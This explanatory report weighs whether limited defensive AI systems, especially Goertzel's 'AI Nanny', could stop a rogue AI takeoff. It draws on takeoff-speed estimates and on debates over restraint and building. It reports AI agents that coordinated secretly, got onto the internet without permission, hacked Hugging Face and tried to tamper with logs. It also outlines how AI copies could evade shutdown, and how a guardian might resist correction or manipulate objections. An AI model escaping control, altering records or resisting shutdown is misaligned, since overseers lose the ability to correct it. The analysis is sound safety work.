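# Could a few limited defensive AI systems stop a rogue AI takeoff without becoming a danger themselves?

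## What a rogue takeoff is and what a defender would have to do

A rogue AI is an artificial intelligence (AI) system that acts outside human control and against what its developers and users intend. Defensive AI means AI systems that people build or use to prevent, detect, contain or remove rogue AI. To beat a dangerous system, a defender may need abilities that would make it dangerous too if its own goals turned out to be wrong.

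Alignment is the effort to build AI that pursues the goals its developers and users intend. A system can be misaligned without being rogue. For example, a chatbot that flatters people against its developer's wishes is misaligned, but the developer can still retrain it or switch it off. Misuse is a different problem, since a criminal who uses an obedient AI to break into a bank is still in control of it.

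A real case from July 2026 fits the definition fairly well. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI set roughly 1,200 AI agents, each supposedly isolated from the others, to work on hacking tests. The agents coordinated over a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission, broke into the AI company Hugging Face and tried to tamper with the records of their actions.

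Those agents were nowhere near able to overpower humanity. Holden Karnofsky argues in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, on the blog Cold Takes, that a rogue population would not need superintelligence (ability far beyond the human level) to do so, because numbers might be enough. On his simplified estimate, whoever trained the first human-level system could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies of it for about a year each, equal to roughly 5–10% of the world's working-age population. He doubts that unplugging the servers would stop them, since the copies could recruit people to rent servers for them, or appear to be working normally inside a company's own data centre. He assumes for the sake of argument that the systems want to defeat humanity and cooperate to do it, so his essay leaves open whether they would try.

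Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. A hard takeoff lasts hours to months, too fast for people and institutions to respond while it happens. A soft takeoff is slow enough for them to respond. In a rogue takeoff, people have lost control of the AI that is becoming more capable. Hard and soft takeoffs could also happen with humans still in charge, and an AI could go rogue without becoming more capable.

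A hard takeoff is usually attributed to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve AI systems, which then improve AI further. I. J. Good proposed the idea in 1965. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats it as a feedback process that can run through AI agents, human researchers, automated tests and data centres together, so long as the gains of one round add to the capacity for the next. The paper reserves the phrase "autonomous recursive self-improvement" for the stronger version, where AI does most of the work with little human direction. A ban on self-improvement by a defender would therefore have to cover more than edits to its own code, because the defender could still design a better successor.

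### Local and global solutions

If one company fully aligned its own system, every other developer's system would still be as dangerous as before. In *Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem*, Turchin, Denkenberger and Green (2019) therefore distinguish local solutions from global ones. A local solution makes one AI system safe, for instance by aligning it or confining it to a sealed computer, while a global solution makes every AI system on Earth safe. They see two main ways for a local solution to become global: an international agreement spreads it, or the first AI built on it becomes the only power in the world.

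They sort the global solutions by how many AI systems eventually exist, which gives four groups.

The first option is to have no advanced AI, which governments could attempt by banning it or by cutting off something scarce that its makers need. Turchin and colleagues think that only a powerful global government could enforce a ban. The scarcest input they identify is chip factories, of which there were around 200 in the world when they wrote, but they concede that there may already be enough computers to build advanced AI.

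The second group is "one AI", in which the first superintelligent system prevents the creation of any others. It includes military conquest, peaceful unification through skilled negotiation, and a standing guardian that Ben Goertzel named the "AI Nanny". Turchin and colleagues press the political objection hardest. An American AI that stops a Chinese one may be committing an act of war, and a rival who learned of the plan might attack before the AI was finished.

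In the third group, many AI systems together act as police. Their combined intelligence far exceeds that of any single rogue, and they stop any one system from growing without limit. This works only if the police AIs stay on the human side. Karnofsky's Cold Takes essay argues, against the hope for a "balance of power", that if AIs are willing to coordinate against people, what matters is the total strength of AIs against the total strength of humans.

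In the last group, humans inside AI, people augment themselves with AI or become part of it. This group is the least relevant to limited defenders because it leaves no separate defender to limit.

### The condition a defender has to meet

Builders can limit a defender's goals, for example by giving it one bounded task. They can also limit its capabilities, for example by leaving out all knowledge of some field or any means of improving itself. Either kind of limit may leave the defender too weak to stop a rogue takeoff.

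Two terms coined for this report make the trade-off easier to follow. The strength requirement is the least capability at which a defender beats the strongest rogue AI of the day. The safety ceiling is the greatest capability at which people can still trust the limits on a system. A defender can be both effective and safe only while

strength requirement ≤ safety ceiling.

A limited defender can work only if the capability it needs to stop a rogue AI is below the level at which it becomes too dangerous to trust. If the capability it needs is above that level, a defender whose capability falls between the two levels is both too strong to trust and too weak to win.

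This condition greatly simplifies the problem. Capability is not a single number, since a system might be very good at spotting intruders and very bad at persuasion, and trust in a set of limits presumably fades gradually. The condition is still useful because it shows where the proposals differ. The strength requirement depends on how capable the rogue AI is and on the offence-defence balance, which is how much a defender must spend or be able to do to stop an attacker of a given strength. If the rogue has capability *A*, a defender needs *k* times as much to stop it, and the ceiling is *C*, the condition becomes *kA* ≤ *C*.

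Each position tries to change one of these quantities. People who call for restraint want to keep *A* small, so that there is no very capable system that could go rogue. Better defences lower *k*. If software is more secure, for example, an intruder has to be more capable to break in, and a weaker defender can protect it. Research on alignment and control raises *C*. The net of AIs fits less neatly, because its supporters hope that many defenders, each under the ceiling, can meet the requirement together.

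### A tenfold head start

The condition leaves out time, which is most of the problem in a hard takeoff. Suppose a defender's builders have barred it from improving itself, and it starts ten times as capable as a rogue AI that keeps doubling its own capability. The rogue catches up after about 3.3 doublings, because 2^3.3 ≈ 10. That takes about 100 days if the rogue doubles every 30 days, and about 3 days if it doubles daily.

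A hundredfold head start lasts 6.6 doublings, only twice as long as a tenfold one, so if the rogue doubles its capability daily, the lead is gone within a week. The same arithmetic applies to better defences. The example takes *k* to be 1, so the two sides are evenly matched when they are equally capable. If a defender could win with only half the rogue's capability, it would gain one more doubling, which is a month in the slow case and a day in the fast one.

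Human engineers could upgrade the defender. If they doubled its capability every 60 days against a rogue that doubled every 30, the tenfold lead would last about 200 days instead of 100, though every upgrade would also bring the defender closer to its safety ceiling. The lead only has to last until the defender finds and shuts down the rogue. If that happens on day 5, it doesn't matter that the rogue would have overtaken the defender on day 100.

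### How near a hard takeoff looks

Nobody has measured how fast a rogue AI would double its capability. The closest evidence comes from AI companies, whose systems do a growing share of their research and development (R&D).

Chan and colleagues ask whether this could set off an "intelligence explosion", an acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. That is roughly a hard takeoff at the slower end of the range. They describe a software feedback loop in which better AI systems act as a larger and faster research workforce, which then produces still better systems without waiting for new chip factories. Chan's co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic (the developer of the Claude models).

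Whether the loop speeds up or fades depends on what Chan and colleagues call *r*, the returns to research effort. New ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out. If *r* is above 1, the growing workforce more than makes up for this and progress accelerates; if *r* is below 1, it doesn't, and progress fades. Chan and colleagues use estimates from Ho and Whitfill that put *r* between 1.2 and 1.9 in three subfields of AI research. They calculate from these that, once AI does all of the research, each doubling of software quality would take about 76% as long as the one before. Starting from a doubling time of 4.5 months, the pace of progress would rise tenfold in about a year and a half, and a year's worth of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

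These figures also give a more realistic timescale for the head-start example. If a rogue AI followed that curve with a leading developer's computing power, and if software quality stood in for capability, a tenfold lead would last about 11 months at the start and a little over a month once the pace had risen tenfold. Chan and colleagues do not make this estimate, which extends their calculation. A rogue AI on stolen or rented servers would have far fewer chips and would presumably improve more slowly.

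The estimates of *r* are uncertain. Two of the three 90% intervals reach well below 1, one of them down to 0.38, so the data do not rule out a fizzle. The estimates also come from years when computing power was growing quickly, and some of the gains credited to better software may have come from the extra chips. Compute could also limit progress if useful experiments must grow along with the largest training runs. In that case, the limited data available are evidence against a software-driven explosion. Chan and colleagues report all of these problems, along with possible bottlenecks from data, tasks that resist automation, and training runs that can take three months or more.

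In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) estimate whether the loop is now strong enough for "self-sustaining acceleration", where AI keeps speeding up AI progress without any growth in human labour or training compute. They find that this requires each one-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a composite of benchmark scores, to make AI research at least 15% more productive. Their rough estimate of the actual increase per point since coding agents arrived is 9%. The loop was therefore well below the threshold in September 2026, although they add that the return has been rising lately. The estimate relies on engineers' reports of their own productivity, which are weak evidence.

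Cunningham and colleagues also warn that an acceleration might be confined to work that a computer can easily check, such as optimising algorithms, coding and parts of mathematics. That would be disappointing for the economy, but it shouldn't reassure a defender much, because breaking into computers is close to coding.

Newer evidence came out on 5 November 2026, after METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had spent about eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's finding that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause and attributed perhaps 80% of the current speed-up to AI itself.

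Two years of progress in one is remarkable, but it is not a hard takeoff. It also doesn't show that the loop has crossed Cunningham and colleagues' threshold, because AI can speed up research without each gain producing a larger one. Humans still direct the work and use the models mainly as assistants, though METR sees "some signs that fully autonomous contributions will play a larger role soon", according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Infobae reports that METR also gives reasons to discount the 1.9, including that the index covers tasks that are easy to verify and that progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow. Outsiders cannot check much of the other evidence, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October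 2026* (2026).

Some forecasters have still shortened their timelines sharply. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. The term roughly means AI so good at research that a company would rather keep it than the world's best human team working without AI. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of the speed-up they now infer at under 4%. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) agrees that timelines should be shorter but puts the chance for 2027 somewhat below one half. These forecasts add limited evidence beyond METR's finding, because Lifland and colleagues name the METR report as the biggest single reason for their change of mind. They also published in a hurry and warn that the modelling may contain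 errors.

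## Whether safety requires building powerful tools or only holding back

The simplest protection against rogue AI would be not to build any AI capable enough to go rogue and win. If holding back is enough, nobody needs a defensive AI strong enough to be dangerous. Some people who take the danger seriously think this restraint can't last, and that someone will have to build a powerful protective system. Others think building such a system is itself a likely way to lose control.

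### The case for building

A company that holds back alone can at best limit the risk from its own AI. Joe Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, describes two ways to do this. The company can drop out of the race, but whoever stays in keeps creating the risk. If it is ahead, it can slow down and use its lead for safety work, but only until competitors catch up. Carlsmith works at Anthropic but writes for himself.

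Over time, more people become able to build dangerous AI. Carlsmith cites an estimate by Ho and colleagues that the computing power needed for a given level of performance has halved roughly every 8 months (95% confidence interval 5 to 14). At that rate, if the leading developer paused, a rival with a tenth of its computing power would catch up in a little over two years, and a rival with a hundredth in about four and a half. A real pause would probably slow this progress, since there would be fewer researchers and fewer chips for experiments, but AI that does the research could speed it up again.

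The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2019), in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, imagines how bad such a spread could get if anyone could make a nuclear bomb from a battery, a piece of metal and some glass. A government that understood the danger might close every physics department, but some of the banned physicists would guess the reason, and scientists abroad would discover the method independently. Bostrom considers it luck that real bombs need kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium.

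Bostrom hypothesises that if technology keeps developing, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop small groups from breaking the law, the world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. Devastation means harm at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population or the loss of more than half of global GDP for over a decade. Bostrom says it is an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

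A vulnerability can close if people invent an affordable protection against it. If no protection is possible, the world stays vulnerable, and only much stronger policing and global governance can keep it safe. Bostrom's argument therefore supports building a protective AI only if it would work, or would do the policing. A commenter on *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* also quotes him as saying that the case for surveillance and global governance is only about as strong as the vulnerable world hypothesis is probable.

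Daniel Dewey (2015), in *Long-term strategies for ending existential risk from fast takeoff*, applies similar reasoning to AI. If every AI project carries some risk of a catastrophic fast takeoff, humanity's chance of survival "will decay exponentially until the period of risk is ended". Many projects will be unable or unwilling to pay for proper safety work, so one project's success at it does not end the period. Dewey finds four kinds of strategy that could:

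- international coordination between governments;
- a sovereign AI, which acts on its own to end the danger;
- an AI-empowered project, in which a group of people uses powerful AI to end it;
- some other decisive technological advantage.

Dewey's argument shows that something has to end the period of risk, but not that anyone has to build a powerful AI, because international coordination could also end it, and that is a form of restraint. A supporter of building also has to argue that governments won't agree on restraint, or that their agreement won't last. In the slides for *What could we do about intelligence explosion?* (2014), Dewey judged that it was probably too hard to plan a complete solution with so little information, and recommended research that would leave people in the future better informed and better coordinated.

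Developers can also choose what to build first. Differential technological development means speeding up technologies that protect people and slowing down those that threaten them, so that the protection arrives in time. One example would be using AI to fix flaws in the world's software before other AI can exploit them.

Carlsmith proposes something similar for alignment, which he calls "AI for AI safety". He means using AI labour to improve civilisation's capacity to handle the alignment problem. He describes two feedback loops. The capability loop is recursive self-improvement. In the safety loop, AI that people can already trust helps with alignment research, risk evaluation and the enforcement of limits, which lets people trust somewhat stronger AI, which then helps more. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, he argues that this is urgent because if AI speeds up only the capability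 loop, human safety researchers will be too few and too slow to keep up.

The safety loop may not be able to run as fast. Cunningham and colleagues warned that AI may mainly speed up work that a computer can check. A computer can measure whether a program runs faster, but nobody has an equally simple test for whether an AI is hiding its goals.

### The case for holding back

A tool strong enough to stop every other AI project could be the first AI able to overpower humanity. Its builders would have to test its limits on the tool itself, the system that would do the most damage if those limits failed.

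In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) argues that governments should "close the gates" to AI that combines high autonomy, broad generality and superhuman intelligence. He thinks nobody knows how to make such a system reliably care about people. He also objects to building it first and judging its safety afterwards, because its owners will have spent a huge amount of money on it and badly want to use it, and others will want to steal it.

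Aguirre doubts that one generation of AI can safely align the next. He compares the plan to a fern that enlists a first-grader to look after it. The child writes instructions for a second-grader, who writes some for a third-grader, and so on up to the chief executive of General Motors. Even if every handover seemed to go well, General Motors would not be run for the fern's benefit. The analogy is partly fair, but it assumes that nobody in the chain can check the work of those above them, and Carlsmith's plan depends on people and trusted AIs being able to do that.

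The argument for building also gives every group a reason to race, since every group can think of itself as the careful one. A chapter of Aguirre's essay, *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?*, lists four ways a race could end: agreement or outside force stops it, one side wins and stops the others, the racers destroy one another's ability to continue, or several reach superintelligence at about the same time. The builder of a protective AI is aiming for the second. Like Turchin and colleagues, Aguirre thinks this would invite an attack. The AI would endanger everyone who is behind in the race even if its makers could control it, and would endanger the makers too if they couldn't.

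Carlsmith thinks that racing is less inevitable than people often assume. In his example, the chance of extinction is 50% if your country rushes to build superintelligence and its rival doesn't, 60% if the rival gets there first, and 10% if neither rushes. Your country therefore has a reason to rush if its rival is rushing, but if the rival is holding back, rushing adds 40 percentage points to the risk of extinction, and winning may well not be worth that. Both sides can then agree to go slowly, provided that each believes the other will. The example fails if one government thinks the danger is imaginary, because that government would rush anyway.

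Supporters of restraint think governments could enforce it through hardware. Aguirre notes that one company, ASML, makes the machines that etch advanced AI chips, and another, TSMC, manufactures the vast majority of the chips. He proposes hard caps on how much computation goes into training an AI and on how fast the finished system can run. The chips could help enforce these caps with locks like those that make stolen phones useless. A chip could connect only to chips on an approved list, or stop working when a regulator stops renewing its licence. Its response time could also show roughly where it is. Because no signal travels faster than light, a chip that replies to a message within a thousandth of a second must be within about 150 kilometres of the sender.

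Better algorithms would weaken a fixed cap on computing power. If the computing power needed for a given performance keeps halving every 8 months, then in four years developers could build within the cap a system that would take 64 times as much computation today. Governments would have to keep lowering the cap, or restrict research on algorithms as well. Carlsmith thinks that being confident nobody anywhere was secretly doing such research would require surveillance that would be frightening in itself.

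The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) once planned to build a limited AI itself, but its Technical Governance Team now favours a halt. The team's *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) proposes that governments first build an "Off Switch", meaning the technical, legal and institutional means to stop frontier AI development on demand. Governments would then use it to halt development, which would resume only when the field had justified confidence that it could continue without catastrophe. The paper compares this plan with three others. In a US National Project, the American government races to get powerful AI first and then controls everyone else's, much like Dewey's AI-empowered project. Light-Touch is roughly today's world. Under a Threat of Sabotage, countries hold one another back by threatening to wreck rival projects.

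| Course | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Bad lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of Sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

"Lock-in" means the world gets stuck with something harmful, such as a permanent global dictatorship. The ratings are the team's own judgement. They assume each course actually happens, so the low risks in the first row apply to a halt that works. The team admits that a halt would be difficult to implement and would delay the benefits of AI. It also says a halt is not a complete strategy, since the research needed to end it safely could take decades.

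MIRI's team is also pessimistic about "defensive acceleration", the idea of investing heavily in defensive technologies and relying on them to beat offensive ones, because some weapons, especially biological ones, look much easier to make than to defend against. RAND, a research institute, likewise concluded that prevention matters most.

According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit, called in July 2026 for delaying superintelligence until 2040. It proposes doing this by slowing research, forcing AI companies to be more transparent and spreading power across more companies and countries. The group accepts that superintelligence is coming and wants the world to be ready.

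Most supporters of restraint accept some protective tools. Aguirre wants "Tool AI", which can be very capable as long as it doesn't combine autonomy, generality and superhuman intelligence, and he expects such tools to help people govern stronger AI. He disagrees with the builders about whether these tools would be enough. Carlsmith suspects that giving up systems that combine all three traits will mean losing more than Aguirre hopes.

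### A century of small risks

If rogue AI had a 1% chance of destroying civilisation each year (an invented figure), the chance of surviving a century would be 0.99^100, or about 37%.

Now suppose that someone can build a protective tool. Building it carries a one-off risk of 20%, and if all goes well it cuts the yearly risk to 0.1%. The chance of surviving the century is

0.80 × 0.999^100 ≈ 72%.

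Building the tool is better by a wide margin. It remains the better choice at any one-off risk up to about 60%, so a person could think the tool more likely than not to kill everyone and still be right to build it.

Waiting doesn't look good either. If the builders spend 20 years making the tool safer while the yearly risk stays at 1%, waiting is better only if they cut the one-off risk from 20% to below about 4%. With a 14-year delay, from 2026 to 2040, they would have to cut it to about 9%.

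The results depend heavily on the example's assumption that restraint has no effect, so the yearly risk stays at 1% however hard governments try. Supporters of restraint would reject that assumption. If an agreement could hold the yearly risk to 0.3% for the whole century, the chance of survival would be about 74% without any tool, slightly higher than with one.

The tool also has to work. If it cuts the yearly risk only to 0.8%, the chance of surviving the century is 36%, and the builders have taken a 20% risk of catastrophe for no gain. Even a tool that works as planned takes about 25 years to make up for its one-off risk, so building it would be a mistake if people would otherwise find a safer solution sooner.

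The example also treats the one-off risk as known. Suppose instead that a design is equally likely to carry a 5% risk or a 75% risk, and nobody can tell which. The average is 40%, so by the same arithmetic, building is still the better choice. But if a test could reveal the true risk, the builders could go ahead at 5% and stop at 75%, and waiting for the test would be worthwhile even if it took almost 20 years. This is a strong argument for research on evaluating AI that doesn't depend on optimism about the tool. Without such a test, the estimate of the risk will probably come from the people who want to build, who are likely to be the most optimistic.

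The example also has only one builder. If four rival groups each build their own tool, each with an independent 20% risk, the chance of survival falls back to 37%, the same as if nobody had built anything. A fifth group lowers it to 30%. An argument for building that is sound for one group can therefore lead to disaster when several groups act on it.

| What happens | Chance of surviving the century |
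|---|---|
| Nobody builds a tool and the yearly risk stays at 1% | 37% |
| One group builds a tool with a 20% one-off risk | 72% |
| Nobody builds a tool and restraint holds the yearly risk to 0.3% | 74% |
| Five groups each build a tool with a 20% one-off risk | 30% |

### Restraint that buys time for tools

Carlsmith holds a middle view, in which restraint gives people time to develop ways of making AI safe. He imagines repeated safety checks rather than one long pause that ends when somebody solves alignment. Developers would have to show at each new level of capability that their systems were safe enough to continue, and in the meantime they would use the AI they already had for alignment research.

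In the invented example, this is much easier to justify than waiting while everyone else carries on. If restraint holds the yearly risk to 0.3% during a 20-year wait, the wait is worthwhile if research cuts the tool's one-off risk from 20% to below about 17%. A shorter wait requires a smaller reduction. Even if restraint doesn't lower the yearly risk, a five-year wait is worthwhile if the one-off risk falls to about 16%.

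Carlsmith makes a similar calculation for a pause that works perfectly, where the only downside is delaying the benefits of safe superintelligence. He puts the risk of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI at about 0.1% a year, and an average person's risk of dying at about 0.75% a year. Even if safe superintelligence would remove both risks, each year of delay is worthwhile if it cuts the risk of losing control by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. He thinks that is easy to achieve for at least a few years, while the simpler safety problems remain unsolved.

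Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares developing superintelligence to having risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, which in this case is ordinary death. Considering only the interests of people alive today, he finds that even high chances of catastrophe are often worth accepting, and that it is often best to reach human-level AI quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment. Carlsmith objects that this leaves out future generations and that Bostrom's death rate of 2.5% a year is too high. The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, calls the position abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom warns that he has not analysed how to minimise existential risk, which is the question a defender against rogue AI has to answer.

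A long pause may also be dangerous. In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Sarah Kreps argues that the main danger lies in the years of uncertainty before human-level AI arrives, when governments may misjudge one another, and that faster development could make the world more stable. Her argument concerns war between states, so it doesn't show that faster development would protect against an AI that nobody controls.

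The harder problem for the middle view is whether a pause would hold. Carlsmith thinks a large coalition of countries could, by controlling computing power, be reasonably confident for at least a few years that nobody was building a world-ending AI. He doubts this would work for decades, because algorithms keep improving and secret research is hard to detect. A few years may still help a lot, since he expects the first years of extra alignment research to be the most valuable.

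Somebody also has to decide when it is safe to go on. Within one country, a regulator can inspect a company's methods and keep them secret from its competitors, as regulators already do for aircraft and medicines. This is much harder between the United States and China. If an American project explained to international inspectors why its AI was safe, it might reveal its algorithms to Beijing. A secret project there could then use them, which would shorten the pause for everyone.

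The countries could share their algorithms openly, but the leading country would have to give up its advantage. A single country or coalition could instead become strong enough to impose the pause on everyone else, probably with the help of powerful AI. Carlsmith counts this concentration of power among his central worries about restraint. It would also bring back the original problem, because people would again have to trust a very powerful AI to protect them from other AIs.

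## A standing guardian over all other AI

In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposes using one powerful AI to hold back all the others. It would be somewhat more intelligent than people, watch the whole world and stop anyone from building something more dangerous. After 200 years it would give up control. Goertzel hopes that by then people would know how to create a good "Singularity", the point at which AI far beyond human ability transforms the world.

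He doesn't much like the idea. He calls it odious, but he thinks government is odious too, and that people need both. His argument has five premises:

- Nobody can realistically halt the progress of technology.
- As technology advances, people can do more damage with less intelligence and fewer resources.
- People will become less and less able to monitor dangerous technology themselves.
- A guardian is much easier to build than an AI that would reliably bring about a good Singularity.
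- A permanent or very long ban on new technology is undesirable.

The last premise is a value judgement, and Goertzel considers the others likely but not certain. Supporters of a halt would dispute the first because they think governments can control the supply of chips. Critics of the guardian mostly attack the claim that it would be easier to build.

In *Should humanity build a global AI nanny to delay the singularity*, Goertzel (2012) also considers a guardian that prevents the Singularity forever. This conflicts with his earlier premise about permanent bans, but the guardian would be nearly the same machine as the nanny, without the handover.

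### What the parts are for

Goertzel describes a general class of systems and leaves the detailed design open. He doesn't give a reason for every part, but each one addresses a fairly clear danger.

| Part of the guardian | Danger it answers |
|---|---|
| Intelligence as far above ours as ours is above that of apes | People outwit it |
| Links to surveillance systems worldwide, online and in the physical world | Someone builds a dangerous AI in secret |
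| Control of a huge number of robots, with links to buildings, robot factories and self-driving cars | It finds a threat but can't act |
| Explicit goals, and a design that picks whatever action best serves them | Nobody knows what it is trying to do |
| A strong inhibition against changing its goals | It turns to purposes of its own |
| A strong inhibition against raising its intelligence rapidly | It becomes a runaway AI itself |
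| A duty to prevent technologies that threaten its other goals | A rival overpowers it |
| A strong inhibition against acts that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew in advance | It becomes a tyrant |
| A duty to listen when thoughtful people suggest it has misread its goals | Its builders made a mistake |
| A duty to hand over to a more intelligent AI within 200 years | It rules for ever |
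| A duty to help end disease, involuntary death and scarcity | People suffer and die while they wait |

Almost all of the safeguards restrict the guardian's goals. The only one that restricts its capabilities is the limit on raising its intelligence. Goertzel puts no limit on its reach, which extends into people's homes and cars. If the goals turned out to be wrong, very little else would protect people.

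### Safeguards that conflict

The guardian has to stay ahead of rivals that may grow quickly, without growing quickly itself. Goertzel argues that it would catch them early, and compares it to a friendly, highly intelligent person supervising the projects of a room full of chimps. The comparison is reasonable for unaided humans, but a secret project might have a capable AI of its own. If the guardian started out ten times as capable as a hidden rival that doubled its capability every month, it would have about 100 days to find the rival before it caught up. The guardian's success would therefore depend much more on its surveillance than on its intelligence.

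The guardian also has to exist before its rivals. One reader replied to Goertzel that several human-level AIs would probably appear around the same time, and that the guardian might not be the strongest.

Goertzel forbids only *rapid* increases in intelligence. If the guardian's capability rose by 1% a year, it would be about 7 times as capable after 200 years, and at 3% a year, about 370 times as capable. A guardian that started below the safety ceiling could end up far above it without breaking the rule. If its builders forbade all improvement instead, the guardian would have to police two centuries of new technology with its original abilities.

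The guardian's duty to block threats could also stop people from correcting it. If engineers found an error in its goals after ten years and wrote a fix, the fix would stop the guardian from carrying out its present goals. The fix would therefore arguably be a technology that the guardian must prevent, as would an off switch. Goertzel relies here on the guardian's instruction to be open to suggestions, but he admits that it might misinterpret that too. He answers only "Oops" when he imagines someone asking what happens if people discover a fatal flaw shortly after switching it on, too late to undo the mistake.

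Althaus (2011), in *LINK*, posted extracts from the essay on the forum LessWrong, where the commenter jimrandomh went through the safeguards one by one. He saw some merit in the proposal, but he called the openness to suggestions a security hole, because people could talk the system out of right interpretations as well as wrong ones. He thought it might work if the guardian listened only to a small group of exceptionally good thinkers, provided they kept their sanity and values as they aged.

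He was also doubtful about the rule against acts that most people would oppose. Whether people object to a plan depends heavily on how it is presented, which the guardian could control. It could split an objectionable plan into innocent-looking steps, or choose a plan too complex for people to understand. Or people might come to trust it and stop objecting to anything. The rule also gives minorities little protection, since a majority may be happy to see them mistreated.

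The handover has a similar problem. The guardian's successor must be more intelligent than the guardian, which makes it the kind of technology the guardian is supposed to prevent. As jimrandomh pointed out, people would need to do research and build prototypes before the successor could take over. The researcher Carl Shulman suggested in reply that the ban should probably cover only unauthorised or unsupervised work. That removes the contradiction, but somebody must then authorise the work. Either the guardian would decide when people may replace it, or a committee would have the power to license the construction of superintelligence.

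A fixed date makes this worse. Goertzel accepts that if people learned how to build a safe successor after 20 years, they might have to wait another 180, which he thinks would be fine because life would be pleasant. If they still hadn't learned after 200 years, he would launch the guardian again. But the original mandate requires the guardian to give control to a more intelligent AI by the deadline, whether or not anyone knows how to make one safe. It would be better to hand over control once a successor passes a safety test, but nobody has such a test, and the 200 years are largely meant for developing one.

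### Whether a guardian needs nearly all of alignment

Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, who worked at the institute now called MIRI, raised a more basic objection. As Turchin and colleagues summarise it, making a guardian safe would mean solving almost all the safety problems of a self-improving AI.

Goertzel compares his guardian with "Friendly AI", Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal for an AI that improves itself far beyond human ability while keeping goals that are good for people. He thinks nobody has any idea how to build a Friendly AI. His guardian looks easier to build because it doesn't have to keep its goals through a long series of redesigns, each by a more intelligent version of itself. He finds it "wholly implausible" that the guardian could be harder.

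On LessWrong, Vladimir Nesov argued that building a guardian AI is harder than just giving an AI good goals, because the usual difficulties apply with similar strength and the guardian must also fulfil a specific wish. Another commenter, MinibearRex, noted that an AI more intelligent than its makers can presumably build one more intelligent than itself, so the danger of an intelligence explosion remains. The guardian's builders would be relying on an inhibition to prevent this, and they would have to specify it correctly.

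Goertzel also doubts that the guardian would want to change its goals. He argues that power's tendency to corrupt is a fact about human psychology, and that a machine designed to pursue certain goals has no reason to swap them for selfish ones. This is a good reply to people who expect an AI to become greedy, but a weaker one to Steve Omohundro, who argued that AI systems would tend to seek resources and protect themselves. Goertzel calls Omohundro's arguments mainly evolutionary and says they apply to AIs competing with rough equals. But as Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015) describe those arguments in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, extra resources and continued existence are useful for nearly any goal, so a system may seek them without any competition and without changing its goals. A guardian that wanted only to keep the world safe would still have a reason to resist being switched off.

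Supporters of a guardian can also reply that keeping order is a smaller goal than realising ideal human values. Unlike a Friendly AI, the guardian can do its job without an answer to what kind of future people should have, just as a police officer can stop a burglary without a theory of the good life. Goertzel has his own hopes for what follows the 200-year delay, but he says the point of the delay is that people would by then know much better what is possible.

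This reply is about half right. The guardian does need to know what counts as harm, even if it doesn't need to know what an ideal world looks like. For example, cutting off the world's electricity would be a very effective way to prevent rogue AI. To rule out this and every other plan that stops dangerous research but does terrible harm, the builders have to specify a great deal of what people care about. Goertzel's list adds disease, death and poverty, which makes the job even bigger. A guardian that only blocked dangerous AI would need far fewer goals, but it would still have to understand the damage it could do in the process.

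Sotala and Yampolskiy reach a similar view in their survey of dozens of responses to the risk from human-level and stronger AI. The guardian would need precisely specified goals to stop other AIs without harming human interests, and they find it unclear how much easier those goals would be to define than the goals of a less restricted AI. They conclude that the proposal "seems to have promise", but that nobody knows whether it can work. They don't list it among the most promising proposals, which include regulation and confining AI.

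They also report doubts that Goertzel himself raised in a paper with Joel Pitt. The guardian would have to come to power ethically, it might behave unpredictably despite best efforts, and it might be harder to build than an AI that improves itself dramatically. This last doubt is compatible with his earlier confidence, because an AI that improves itself without keeping good goals is much easier to build than a Friendly one. But if he is right, a careless project could finish before the guardian is built.

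Goertzel's optimism also depended on his expectation that the first advanced AI systems would have explicit goals that a programmer could write down, as in the designs he was working on. He conceded that turning an AI into a guardian might be harder if it copied the human brain and its designers only weakly understood how it worked. Today's leading systems don't copy the brain, but they are large neural networks whose behaviour comes from training. Their developers can't go in and edit a list of goals, so his safeguards are considerably harder to install than he expected.

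### A guardian without general intelligence

If a guardian as intelligent as Goertzel's has the same problems as any other powerful AI, one response is to build a less intelligent one. Turchin and colleagues describe several weaker versions, the weakest of which is a surveillance network that has little intelligence and enforces a ban on self-improving AI. They hope for a "Goldilocks' path", where the guardian is strong enough to control research but weak enough for people to control.

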